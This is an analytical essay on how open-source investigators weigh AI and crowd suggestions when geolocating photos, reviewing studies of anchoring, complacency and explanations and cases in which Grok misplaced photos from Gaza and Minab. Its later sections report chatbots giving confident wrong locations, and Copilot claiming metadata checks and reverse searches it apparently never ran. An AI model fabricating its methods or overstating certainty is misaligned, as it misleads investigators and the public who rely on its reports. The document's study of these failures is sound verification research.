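The military analyst, who finished 700 metres away, shows why that advice is hard to follow. All three workers had approved the correct cell, but by the study's figures they had also approved about 17 others. He inspected the correct cell and considered it a possible match, but ruled it out because some features didn't line up with the satellite image, which had been taken from a different angle. Near the end of his 30 minutes, he chose another cell that all three workers had approved.

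He had rejected a correct suggestion and accepted a wrong one in the same half hour, so it would make little sense to say that he trusts advice too much or too little. He rejected the correct cell for a specific reason, which would have been a good one if the satellite image had shown the building from directly above.

Three other professionals found the location in two, three and six minutes, before the workers had finished with the correct cell. All three knew what to look for. One was searching for a bridge-like structure beside a canal, and only part of his search area had canals. Suggestions probably influence investigators most when a photo has no such clue, since the lay people in the city task also shifted their estimates more when they were unsure.

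Some investigators already guard against the pull of other people's answers. Benjamin Decker, then a researcher at Harvard University, described how he and his colleagues located an Instagram video of an Islamic State fighter. "We generally double blind each other", he said, meaning that nobody discussed their hypotheses until everyone had finished. Decker was also one of the professionals who temporarily hid the crowd's marks. They explained that if they found a likely match first, independent agreement from others could be valuable confirmation.

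The study can't show how large the pull was. No two professionals worked on the same photo, and none worked without the crowd, because the researchers thought geolocation took too long for a baseline to be feasible. It is also unclear how the findings would apply to AI. A map with dozens of coloured cells encourages investigators to compare places, like the ranked candidates a fingerprint examiner gets from a database, whereas a chatbot often gives one town and several reasons for it.

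### Ignoring good suggestions

People can also give advice too little weight. The dermatologists in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study saw suggestions from a real AI model that was right for 83.3% of the lesions. Their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. More experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often, but experience had no significant effect on how far they moved when they did.

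Only 37 dermatologists took part, and they judged each lesion from a single image, without the patient's history. Dermatologists may also have good reasons to ignore an AI system in a clinic that don't apply in an experiment. Even so, these were professionals examining images, and the "AI" label made no visible difference to how often they changed their answers.

Lay people in the city task came closer to using the advice fully. When the advice was labelled as AI, their final accuracy was 78.7%, compared with about 80.5% for the advice itself.

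*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reviews similar results from other professions. In one study of a bail court, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In another study, access to AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they were overconfident. Neither profession closely resembles open-source investigation, but the results cast doubt on the assumption that experts will simply follow a machine.

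Almog's own experiment suggests embarrassment may be one reason. He recruited 220 Americans online to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They answered first, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone knew they would have a short video call with the researcher afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half also knew he would review how often they had followed the AI and compare that with the average.

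That expectation reduced their use of the AI by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7 points. The review did not affect their pay, and they would never have to meet the researcher again. Almog thinks the effect could be stronger at work, where people know the colleagues judging them and the task reveals more about their ability.

Investigators seem likely to underuse suggestions when geolocating, because they take pride in working out a location from a roofline or a road marking. One professional in the crowd study said he enjoyed the challenge and would turn to the crowd only when he was stumped. If a newsroom asks such a person to log every use of a chatbot, he may ignore some correct suggestions along with the wrong ones, though nobody has tested this on verifiers.

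The consequences of a mistake may also affect which suggestions people resist. Cao and colleagues asked lay people to judge 15 images of skin lesions with help from an AI model that was right about 12 of them. The participants leaned towards false alarms rather than missed cancers, and how readily they changed their answer depended on what it had been. A journalist may accept a suggestion that casts doubt on a caption more easily than one that confirms it, because publishing a false location is usually worse than leaving a video unused. This caution would be reasonable, but it would make her weight of advice vary from case to case.

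Knowing statistics doesn't seem to make people more resistant. In the same study, participants who said they were familiar with probability and statistics were, if anything, more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

### Seeing the suggestion first

In all the experiments on cities, lesions and blurred images, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. But an investigator who starts by uploading the photo to a chatbot sees the suggested town before making an estimate.

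*A Decade of PhotoMappers* (2026), a study of photos that volunteers had mapped after disasters, proposes that AI models should narrow the search and people should make the local judgement. Models can search a large area quickly, but the study found them less consistent with place-specific clues. This division of labour could also pull the investigator's estimate towards the model's, because a person who begins inside the model's search area may never consider a town outside it.

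Like the reliance measures, the weight of advice can't measure the pull of a suggestion that an investigator sees before making her own estimate, because it needs a first estimate made without the suggestion. If she sees Marenza suggested and then answers Marenza, she might have chosen Castelvo without the suggestion, or she might have reached Marenza by herself. Asking her afterwards what she would have guessed won't reliably show which.

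A suggested place probably has more influence on investigators who see it before making their own estimate. Almog cites a 2023 experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people were significantly more likely to adopt an algorithm's feedback if they received it before forming their own view. If the same is true of locations, experiments that make participants answer before seeing a suggestion underestimate its influence on investigators who consult the model straight away. This would also be the main argument for requiring investigators to make their own estimate first.

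Researchers can still measure the pull without a first answer by comparing groups that see different suggestions. Suppose a photo was taken halfway along a straight coast. One group of investigators sees an AI suggestion 200 kilometres north of the true location, and another sees one 200 kilometres south, so the suggestions are 400 kilometres apart. If the groups' average final pins are 100 kilometres apart, the pull is 100/400, or 0.25 of the distance between the suggestions.

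Apart from chance, that difference must come from the suggestions, because everything else is the same. But the figure is an average, so different patterns of error can produce the same value. It would be 0.25 if everyone moved 50 kilometres towards the suggested town, and also if a quarter of each group adopted that town while the rest found the right place. The distinction matters to a newsroom because only the people who adopted the suggested town would publish a seriously wrong location. Researchers would therefore also have to report the individual pins.

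### What a direct experiment would need

A useful experiment would ask some participants for a first answer before they see the suggestion, and show others the suggestion from the start. The difference between the groups would show how much a first answer protects against the suggestion's pull.

For the participants who answer first, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers a good model from quiz competitions. Each team agreed on an answer without help, and a moderator recorded it but didn't say whether it was right. The team then saw guesses from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and could keep its own answer, adopt one of the AI guesses or come up with a new answer. The last option matters especially in geolocation, because a wrong suggestion may lead an investigator to a town that neither she nor the model had named.

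The photos should be unpublished, like those in Bellingcat's tests, so that nobody can find the answer with a reverse image search. They should also be difficult but solvable, and *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) could help the researchers choose them. It describes about 25 million guesses by players of an online geolocation game, which its creators used to assess difficulty and remove scenes without usable clues. But the guesses are spread over nearly 4 million locations, an average of only about six each, and the players are not professional verifiers, so the researchers would have to try the chosen scenes on a few investigators first.

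The wrong suggestions should include both similar towns nearby and implausible ones in other countries. If the experiment used only implausible towns, investigators would look more resistant to wrong suggestions than they are. Some participants should also see the same wrong towns labelled as a colleague's suggestions instead of an AI's, to separate anchoring from automation bias.

Collecting enough answers is a serious obstacle. Suppose 10% of investigators choose a particular wrong town without help, and 30% choose it when an AI model suggests it. Researchers would need about 60 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A study with four groups (no suggestion, a correct AI suggestion, a wrong AI suggestion and a wrong suggestion from a colleague) would need about 240.

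Venkatagiri and colleagues paid each professional $75 for a 90-minute session on one photo. At that rate, 240 answers would take 360 hours and cost $18,000 in fees. Forty people could supply those answers by locating six photos each, which would take each person nine hours. But the study would need more than 40 people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

The researchers would also have to limit how closely they observe the investigators. Almog's participants followed the AI less when they expected someone to review their choices. Professional investigators may do the same if they explain their reasoning aloud to a researcher, and the experiment would then show a weaker pull than they feel when working alone.

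## Do investigators check less once they have a suggestion?

An investigator who sees an AI suggestion may choose the same location she would have chosen without it, but check it less. "Less checking" can mean fewer searches, less time or fewer independent sources. Studies tend to report searches and time because software records both automatically, but a fall in either may be harmless.

A model places the promenade photo in Marenza, but the photo shows Castelvo. One investigator spends 40 minutes running eleven searches, all of which lead to travel pages about Marenza's palms, arches and balustrade, which Castelvo also has. Her colleague opens one street-level image of the Marenza promenade, sees that the headland is on the wrong side and rejects the town in three minutes. His check was much better than hers, even though he ran fewer searches and spent less time.

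Skipping a check does more harm when the check uses independent evidence. Suppose 100 suggestions are wrong and any one check misses 10% of them. One check leaves 10 false locations. A second check against unrelated evidence leaves one, so an investigator who skips it publishes ten times as many false locations. If the second check only repeats the first, for instance on another map service that shows the same satellite picture, all 10 remain and skipping it makes no difference.

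Nobody can compare a roofline with street-level images in five seconds, so an investigator who decides that quickly has not compared them. When people take longer, researchers need to know what they looked at to tell whether they checked.

### Bing against Bing Chat

The closest evidence on geolocation is an experiment by Albatool Wazzan, Stephen MacNeil and Richard Souvenir at Temple University, reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*. They recruited 60 students on campus, with a mean age of 25 and subjects ranging from accounting to physics. They randomly assigned each student to use either Microsoft's Bing search engine or Bing Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT.

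All participants played the same six rounds of a geolocation game in the same order. In each round, they had two minutes to explore a Street View scene and drop a pin on a world map. A pin within a few kilometres of the right place earned the maximum of 5,000 points. They could type as many search queries as they liked, but the rules forbade image search. The researchers excluded five people who never used their search tool, which left 29 with Bing and 26 with Bing Chat.

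| | Bing search | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per round | 1.98 | 1.04 |
| Terms per query | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| Queries phrased as questions | 17% | 73% |
| Rounds with more than one query, from start to end | 55% to 70% | 20% to 55% |
| Mean score | 3,189 | 2,725 |
| Median score | 4,712 | 3,637.5 |

The chatbot users ran about half as many queries (p = 0.003) and scored lower (p = 0.04). The score result is shaky. The researchers' model put the gap at 501 points, with a standard error of 243.5 and a 95% interval from about 24 to 979 points. As they describe it, the model accounts for differences in difficulty between rounds but not for differences in skill between people, so the interval may be too narrow. The groups scored about the same in the first four rounds, and the gap opened in the last two.

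The query counts don't fit very well with the idea that chatbot users got an answer and stopped looking. Users ran more than one query in at least 20% of rounds, rising to 55% in the last. If those percentages cover all rounds, the average of 1.04 queries per round is possible only if users ran no query in more than a fifth of rounds. A chatbot answer could not have cut the search short in those rounds. People may have recognised the place or given up on the tool.

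Some of the answers participants received didn't suggest a location. One participant asked Bing Chat where in the world "H. de Magallanes" street was. It couldn't find the street and asked for more details, but the participant didn't try again and scored 18 points in that round. Another typed a Spanish phrase from the scene with the word "location" and got an explanation that the phrase means "upside down". These participants stopped after a failed query, so asking only once is hardly evidence of too much trust.

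Poor answers could also explain the lower scores. The researchers compared the two tools' responses to the same clue, "Camuzzi gas del sur". The chatbot correctly identified a gas distributor in Argentina, while the search engine showed a map of Ushuaia, which was almost enough to solve the round. Over half of the chatbot users also said they had trouble phrasing their queries. The researchers attribute much of the gap to such differences, and more queries might not have closed it because the chatbot didn't return maps.

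The chatbot was slower too. A delay of a few seconds can't by itself halve the number of queries in two minutes, but users also had to type longer questions and read paragraphs.

The researchers report that no participant used the "Learn more" links that came with each chatbot answer, which is the observation most relevant to independent checking. If so, nobody compared an answer with the pages behind it. But the researchers list as a limitation that they did not assess clicks, so it is unclear how they established this. They also give no figure for how many results the Bing users opened. They describe the chatbot users' search sessions as shorter, but they report numbers of queries, not minutes.

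The participants were not professional verifiers. A survey afterwards asked how familiar they were with image geolocation, but the researchers did not group them by expertise. The chatbot was a text-only tool from 2023, so it had no access to the scene. It helped people interpret a street name or a foreign word, whereas an investigator today can upload the photo and ask where it was taken. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted by Willison in April 2025, said that models had "improved dramatically" at geolocation since Bellingcat's tests in 2023, and they have improved further since.

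Uploading the photo removes most of the difficulties that held the chatbot users back, because users no longer have to describe a roofline in words. It also means that investigators see a plausible town before they have searched for anything, which didn't happen in the experiment. A repeat with current models might well reverse the scores, but it would be more useful if it also recorded what people opened after reading the model's answer.

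### Why checking declines when a system is usually right

Research on automation gives a reason to expect less checking as models improve. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch all of them. Manual tasks stop when she neglects them, while the automated one appears to run itself, so she attends to the manual tasks and isn't watching when the automation fails.

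People check an automated system less when it is right so often that checking rarely finds an error, and when other work competes for their attention. A newsroom on the night of an air strike meets both conditions. A journalist with a suggested location also has to establish when the clip was filmed, find out who uploaded it, look for other footage and answer an editor who wants to publish.

As a hypothetical example of how strong this pressure can be, suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes and always exposes a wrong location. If the model is right half the time, a journalist who checks every suggestion finds an error every 24 minutes on average. If the model is right 95% of the time, she finds one every four hours, and almost any other task will seem a better use of her time.

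It is sensible for an investigator to check a reliable system less closely. This becomes complacency only when she checks less than the system's remaining errors warrant. If a model is wrong one time in 20 and she stops checking, about one in 20 of the locations she accepts will be false. Few newsrooms would tolerate that error rate, even if the model had done well that week.

The account rests on experiments in other fields, such as aviation, though these include experts as well as novices. It may not fully apply to geolocation. A pilot monitoring an automated system has to notice a failure that may come at any moment or not at all, whereas an investigator given a specific location has to decide whether to use it. It is easier to forget to check a gauge than to forget to make that decision. The account would better fit a researcher skimming a map on which a system has already placed 400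 clips, because checking any one of them is a background task.

### What workers say about their own checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, asking how they check what it gives them. A few may have been journalists, since 44 worked in a category that combines media with arts, design, entertainment and sports. The survey was not about geolocation.

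The respondents described 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves on five-point scales. They reported critical thinking in 555 tasks (59%), and did so less often when they were more confident that the AI could do the task.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (the log-odds coefficient was −0.69, and e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). For a task with a 60% chance of critical thinking, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

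In their written answers, 114 people described checking AI output against outside sources, such as a hospital's guidelines or a web search. Another 23 checked the references the AI supplied. As obstacles to checking, 44 people mentioned lack of time and 58 mentioned trouble judging the answer, often because they didn't know the subject. These counts include only people who raised each point, so the true numbers are probably higher.

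Eleven respondents saw checking as outside their job. One, who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns, said another part of the team handled verification. In a news organisation, a suggested location could easily go unchecked if a reporter passes it to a verification desk, expecting the desk to test it, and the desk assumes the reporter already has.

The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people check less, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Easy tasks could produce the same pattern, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a sentence is confident in the result and sees little to think about. Fifty-five people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Checking could also affect confidence, since a person who checks an answer and finds a mistake will have less confidence in the AI afterwards.

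General trust in AI was not significantly linked to reported critical thinking once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the particular task. This fits the explanation that the pattern came from differences between tasks, not from some people being more trusting than others. It isn't conclusive, because the ratings for each task may have absorbed any effect of general trust.

Another weakness of self-reports is that some respondents confused less effort with less critical thinking, often when they were happy with the answer. An investigator who finds a street-level image in one minute instead of ten could report thinking less critically even if her check was just as good. The survey also didn't establish whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't distinguish neglect from justified confidence.

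An experiment could settle the question of cause by varying how reliable or confident the AI appears and recording what people do next. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which synthesizes a research workshop, describes such tests as important and still under way.

The survey is better evidence of where the effort goes. Respondents found that recalling or looking up information took less effort with AI in 72% of the tasks for which they rated it, and more effort in about 4%. For evaluating and quality checking, the figures were 55% and 16%. AI seems to save more work in finding an answer than in checking it. An investigator who expects it to save as much work on both will allow too little time for checking.

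### Checking an article with AI and by hand

Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, observed what people did instead of asking them to remember it. They recruited 24 lay people through university mailing lists and research groups to check statistical claims in an article about films, but lost the data of two, leaving 22. The task was verification, but it involved neither photos nor professional fact-checkers.

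The participants used a browser extension with four tools. One gave an automatic AI verdict and another was a chatbot. The other two did not use AI and let people search the data in a table or plot it in a chart. Participants had half an hour with the article, into which the researchers had inserted three true claims, two misleading ones and one that could not be confirmed or refuted from the data.

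On average, participants used 3.7 of the four tools. Nine mostly started with AI and confirmed its answer by hand, six worked by hand first and used AI as a supplement, and four used both side by side. One person fit two of these groups, and four fit none. Many participants changed their approach from one claim to the next. One began by relying on AI but, after a single wrong automatic verdict, stopped using the verdicts for the rest of the session.

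Participants used the automatic tool on 90 claims. They built a chart 55 times after seeing its verdict, so at least 35 verdicts were not followed by a chart. Some participants may have charted the claim beforehand or looked at the table instead.

Some of the checking was less independent than it looked. A few people checked one AI tool against the other, and one said that agreement between the two made them "mostly sure". Both tools ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. Asking two different chatbots about a photo is only somewhat better. When Bellingcat tested the Dutch beach photo with the Ferris wheel, many models chose the same wrong resort.

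This checking improved the verdicts only slightly. In 79 cases, the researchers could compare the AI's and the participant's verdicts with their own. The AI's verdict matched theirs in 71% of these cases and the participant's in 76%. Both did very well on true claims, but on the 29 misleading ones the AI was right in 12 cases and the participants in 15.

Most of those errors came from a single claim: dramas had the highest average rating, so audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. A chart of the ratings confirms the first part but doesn't test the inference. Similarly, a map showing a promenade in Marenza confirms that the promenade exists but doesn't test whether the photo was taken there.

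Two participants investigated only the claims the AI had picked out. Each judged all four to be true and reported the highest possible confidence, although half of the six planted claims were misleading or impossible to settle. Either the AI's list left those claims out or the participants misjudged them. One of the two had described double-checking the AI's verdicts with a chart, but that would not help find claims missing from the AI's list.

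The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether AI made people check less. Its setting probably encouraged participants to check more than a journalist would when working alone with a chatbot on deadline. Participants had 20 minutes to learn the tools, explained their reasoning aloud, and knew the researchers were interested in how they verified claims.

### What investigators report

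Accounts from open-source investigators cover the relevant people and work, but they are impressions. In *The slow collapse of critical thinking in OSINT due to AI*, Dekens (2026) writes that he has seen analysts who had done solid investigations gradually hand their thinking over to AI. He uses several chatbots every day himself. The essay appeared on the website of ShadowDragon, which sells OSINT software.

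Dekens says analysts used to open a blurry image in three tools, look for metadata, crop out the landmarks and run five reverse image searches. Now, he says, they paste it into an AI tool, read the suggested location and move on. In his hypothetical example, Gemini places a protest photo near the Place de la République in Paris, and the analyst accepts the answer even though the signs are Belgian and the number plates don't fit.

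If analysts work like that, they have dropped every source independent of the model, which is the harmful kind of reduced checking. But the Paris case is hypothetical, and the essay documents no real location that was misidentified this way. The essay also compares past analysts at their most thorough with present ones at their most careless. Even in the past, running five reverse image searches was not the same as finding five independent sources.

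Dekens also overstates the survey by Lee and colleagues. He writes that high trust in AI "consistently led to reduced critical thinking", but the survey found an association, not a cause. He also says the participants stopped verifying, though more than a third of them described checking outside sources. His observations of colleagues may still be right, but the survey doesn't confirm them.

Higgins sounds much less worried. He compared AI to an electric whisk to reassure people who feared for their jobs, and said the result still needs checking. He was describing what the job requires, while Dekens describes what he has seen people do. Both could be right, because an analyst may agree that every location needs checking and still skip the check when busy.

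The military analyst in the crowd experiment had noticed that he was waiting for suggestions to verify. This changed the order of his work, but he still inspected the candidates himself.

Newsrooms that keep verification logs could test these impressions on their own cases. For each published location, they would count the pieces of evidence that didn't come from an AI system, then compare cases from before and after staff began using one. The photos would have to be similarly difficult, since investigators may now attempt images they would once have abandoned. If only the hours spent per case have fallen, Higgins's description fits. If the evidence count has fallen too, that supports Dekens, unless staff have merely stopped recording the evidence.

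## How wrong locations come to be accepted

Some wrong locations are accepted because nobody checks them, but an investigator can also confirm on a map every detail the model cited and still settle on the wrong town. This can happen when the suggested town resembles the true one and the model's explanation includes only features the two share.

### Five clues that fit two towns

In the promenade example, suppose the photo shows Castelvo, but the model chooses Marenza and gives five reasons: the palms, the white balustrade, the hotel's arches, the curve of the bay and a row of globe-shaped streetlamps. All five features are in the photo, and the investigator also finds them in street-level images of Marenza, because both places have them.

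A clue helps to choose between two towns only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Dividing the two probabilities gives the clue's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule combines independent clues by multiplication:

odds after the clues = odds before the clues × the likelihood ratio of each clue

Suppose the investigator starts by thinking Marenza three times as likely as Castelvo, because it was the model's answer. A photo of either promenade would show palms, so the palms have a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do the other four clues. After five successful checks, the odds are still 3 to 1 (3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3), so all of her confidence in Marenza over Castelvo comes from the model's answer.

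The headland, which is missing from the model's output, is much more useful because it is on the wrong side for Marenza unless someone has mirrored the photo. If 2% of such photos are mirrored, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.98, or about 1/49. This lowers the odds of Marenza rather than Castelvo from 3 to about 0.06, or from a 75% chance to about 6%.

The five clues feel like evidence because they do count against other towns. Suppose the coast has 384 seaside towns, and each feature occurs in half of them, independently of the others. Halving 384 five times leaves 12 towns, which narrows the search a lot, but 11 of the 12 are still wrong. In practice more than 12 would probably remain, since resorts with palms also tend to have balustrades.

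The investigator may not realize that Castelvo has the same streetlamps, because she has looked only at images of Marenza.

### Real clues, wrong places

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found similar errors in 2025, when it gave seven chatbot models ten photos by news photographers. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one photo showed a kitchen in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake, but OpenAI's o4-mini-high identified it as being from the early weeks of Russia's war on Ukraine. A similar photo shows a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, and the phrase "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

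Another photo showed the 2024 floods in Valencia. Perplexity correctly identified the city, date and photographer from a number plate, the architecture and the muddy water. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, detected many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy. The shirt was in the photo, and the southern European buildings and floodwater fit Venice well enough. The pile of cars in the street was better evidence, and it pointed away from Venice, whose historic centre has no car traffic.

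The Tow Center asked each model whether the photo was real and what its location, date and source were. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the location, date and photographer. The models did best on location and worst on the photographer. When they got the location wrong, they often got the date and photographer wrong too.

A chatbot can make a wrong location look better supported than it is by choosing other details to fit that location. For example, a chatbot that has wrongly identified the location of a flood photo as Venice will look for a flood there and report its date. An investigator who confirms that Venice flooded on that date may count this as evidence for the location, although the chatbot chose the date to fit Venice.

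Chatbots can also invent evidence. When asked about a photo from an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot gave an answer supposedly based on the file's metadata, three reverse image searches and a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows. The answer was that a John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Few investigators would believe that, but a plausible town would be harder to dismiss if it came with the same list of methods. Answers in The Paper's test also described map work that the models may not have been able to do.

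The Tow Center tested chatbots, not the people who use them, so its results explain how a wrong answer can look convincing but not how often people believe one. The models it tested are now more than a year old. The photos were also well-known news pictures, so the test partly measured whether the chatbots could find a published image.

### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

Most experiments on what people believe have used tasks other than geolocation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online crowdworkers to judge whether claims about Wikipedia topics were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to check. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and received one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

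| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People did almost equally well overall with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), but they took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than those who had no help.

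Based on the figures in the table, explanations therefore lead to higher overall accuracy than passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and to lower accuracy if it is right less often. Nobody has tested whether geolocation works the same way. If it does, an explanation would help someone who needs the country, which good models name correctly for about nine photos in ten, but would hurt someone who needs the street.

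Participants most often said they had accepted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. A list of palms, arches and streetlamps given for a wrong location is consistent and describes the photo accurately, so an investigator can't expect a contradiction to reveal the error.

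People who saw only an explanation had nothing to check it against. An investigator has the photo and a map, so the group that saw both the passages and an explanation is a closer comparison. The rise from 35% to 43% when the passages were added could easily be chance (p = 0.15), so the results don't support the claim in Si and colleagues' introduction that adding them significantly reduced over-reliance. With only 16 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real benefit.

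Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when its single explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when that explanation was right. The method would also be harder to use with a photo, because a suggested location doesn't have an obvious opposite the way a claim does. If the alternative to Marenza is Castelvo, an investigator can't ask for the case for Castelvo until she has thought of it.

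### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations can also reduce errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

Researchers tested crowdworkers on mazes with four possible exits each. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. On small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

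The format of the explanation also mattered. People given written directions ("left, up, right, up") instead of the drawn path accepted wrong exits about as often as those given no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a path that changed colour where it illegally crossed a wall accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

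These results don't contradict those of Si and colleagues, because the explanations differed. In the mazes, every wrong path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error. ChatGPT's wrong explanations often had no visible fault, so people had to read the passages to find the mistake.

The reasons in a geolocation answer are closer to ChatGPT's explanations. To judge how strongly a white balustrade supports Marenza as the location, an investigator has to learn which other towns have one, which is much of the work of locating the photo herself. Looking at Marenza will not reveal a fault in that reason, because Marenza does have a balustrade.

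AI-suggested coordinates can make a location easy to check. If street-level images cover the spot and the photo shows a distinctive layout, an investigator can compare the two in a minute or so. In a war zone with no street-level images and only old satellite pictures, checking may take hours even with the coordinates.

Even a quick comparison is less conclusive than a path that runs through a wall. Coordinates can be in the right town but 300 metres off, so if the view doesn't match, the investigator has reason to check the next street before ruling out the town. In Marenza, she would then keep searching the wrong town.

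### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation that exposes an error helps only if people look at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 283 online participants predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. The task has little in common with geolocation, and none of the participants were student support experts by profession.

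Each participant studied a table of grades and background data for 15 students. For each student, they made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which data had mattered most, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

The researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer in one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The researchers had assumed that people would read the explanations, but participants had little reason to read on in this case, because it was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In almost 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

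The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's predictions, close to the AI's own 73%. But they were not very good at telling when to follow the AI. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong.

Written explanations seem to have persuaded people without improving their judgement. Participants with no experience of AI who read a text switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Those with experience were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, switching in 51% and 37% of cases. These subgroups are small, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. The researchers also tested the texts and bar charts in a later round with a different AI model, which may partly explain why people switched more often with these formats than with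 highlights or no explanation.

If investigators respond similarly, the five reasons for Marenza could make the investigator more willing to accept the town, whether or not she examines them. Someone with years of geolocation experience may be harder to persuade than a participant paid to make 15 predictions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The people who believed Grok

Outside experiments, the best-documented cases of people accepting wrong AI locations involve Grok, which X users can tag under a post to ask where a picture comes from. In August 2025, several news organisations traced false claims about photos from Gaza to Grok's answers.

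*Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, examined two wrong AI answers about where images were taken. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) traced one of those answers from X to Facebook. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), by the AFP journalists Orsini and Mahieddine, described two more. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (2026), written for the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, Chandra reconstructed another case, which followed the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

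| What the image shows | Grok's answer | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Girl begging for food, Gaza, July 2025 | Iraq, 2014 | Many X users dismissed the photo as misinformation |
| Malnourished boy in a post by US Senator Bernie Sanders, Gaza, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 | Users repeated the answer under his post and on Facebook |
| Starving child, Gaza, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 | Users accused the French newspaper Libération of manipulation |
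| Emaciated girl in her mother's arms, Gaza, August 2025 | Yemen, 2018 | Critics accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation |
| Bombed school, Minab, February 2026 | Peshawar, 2014, then Kabul, 2021 | Users accused the Spanish news agency EFE of using an old picture |

The middle column shows the chatbot's errors, and only the last column is evidence that people accepted them. In all five cases, people used a wrong location to dispute a correct one. A fact-checker could make the same mistake by trusting a suggested location over a correct caption and publishing a false debunking, which may do as much harm as attributing a photo to the wrong town.

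The wrong answers were very specific. Grok identified the child in the photo that Caron posted as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, and dated the photo to October 2018. The photo showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told Orsini and Mahieddine that one would typically expect an answer saying such a photo could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. That answer would have described the image fairly, since starvation looks much the same in all of them.

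Asking again did not reliably correct the error. Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake about Mariam, but the next day it again placed her in Yemen. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, also placed her there, so someone who used it to check Grok's answer would have got the same wrong location.

A list of matching details can be weak evidence of location, as the Minab video shows. Within about a day, Grok had placed the video in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Iran. When a user objected that the news footage it had linked to looked different, its reply still gave the location as Peshawar: "Crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car—all match exactly." Apart from the car, those details fit the aftermath of almost any attack on a building. According to Chandra, the linked footage looked nothing like the video, so a reader could have found the error by watching both. Grok later gave the correct location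 in equally certain terms, describing the image as a "100%" match.

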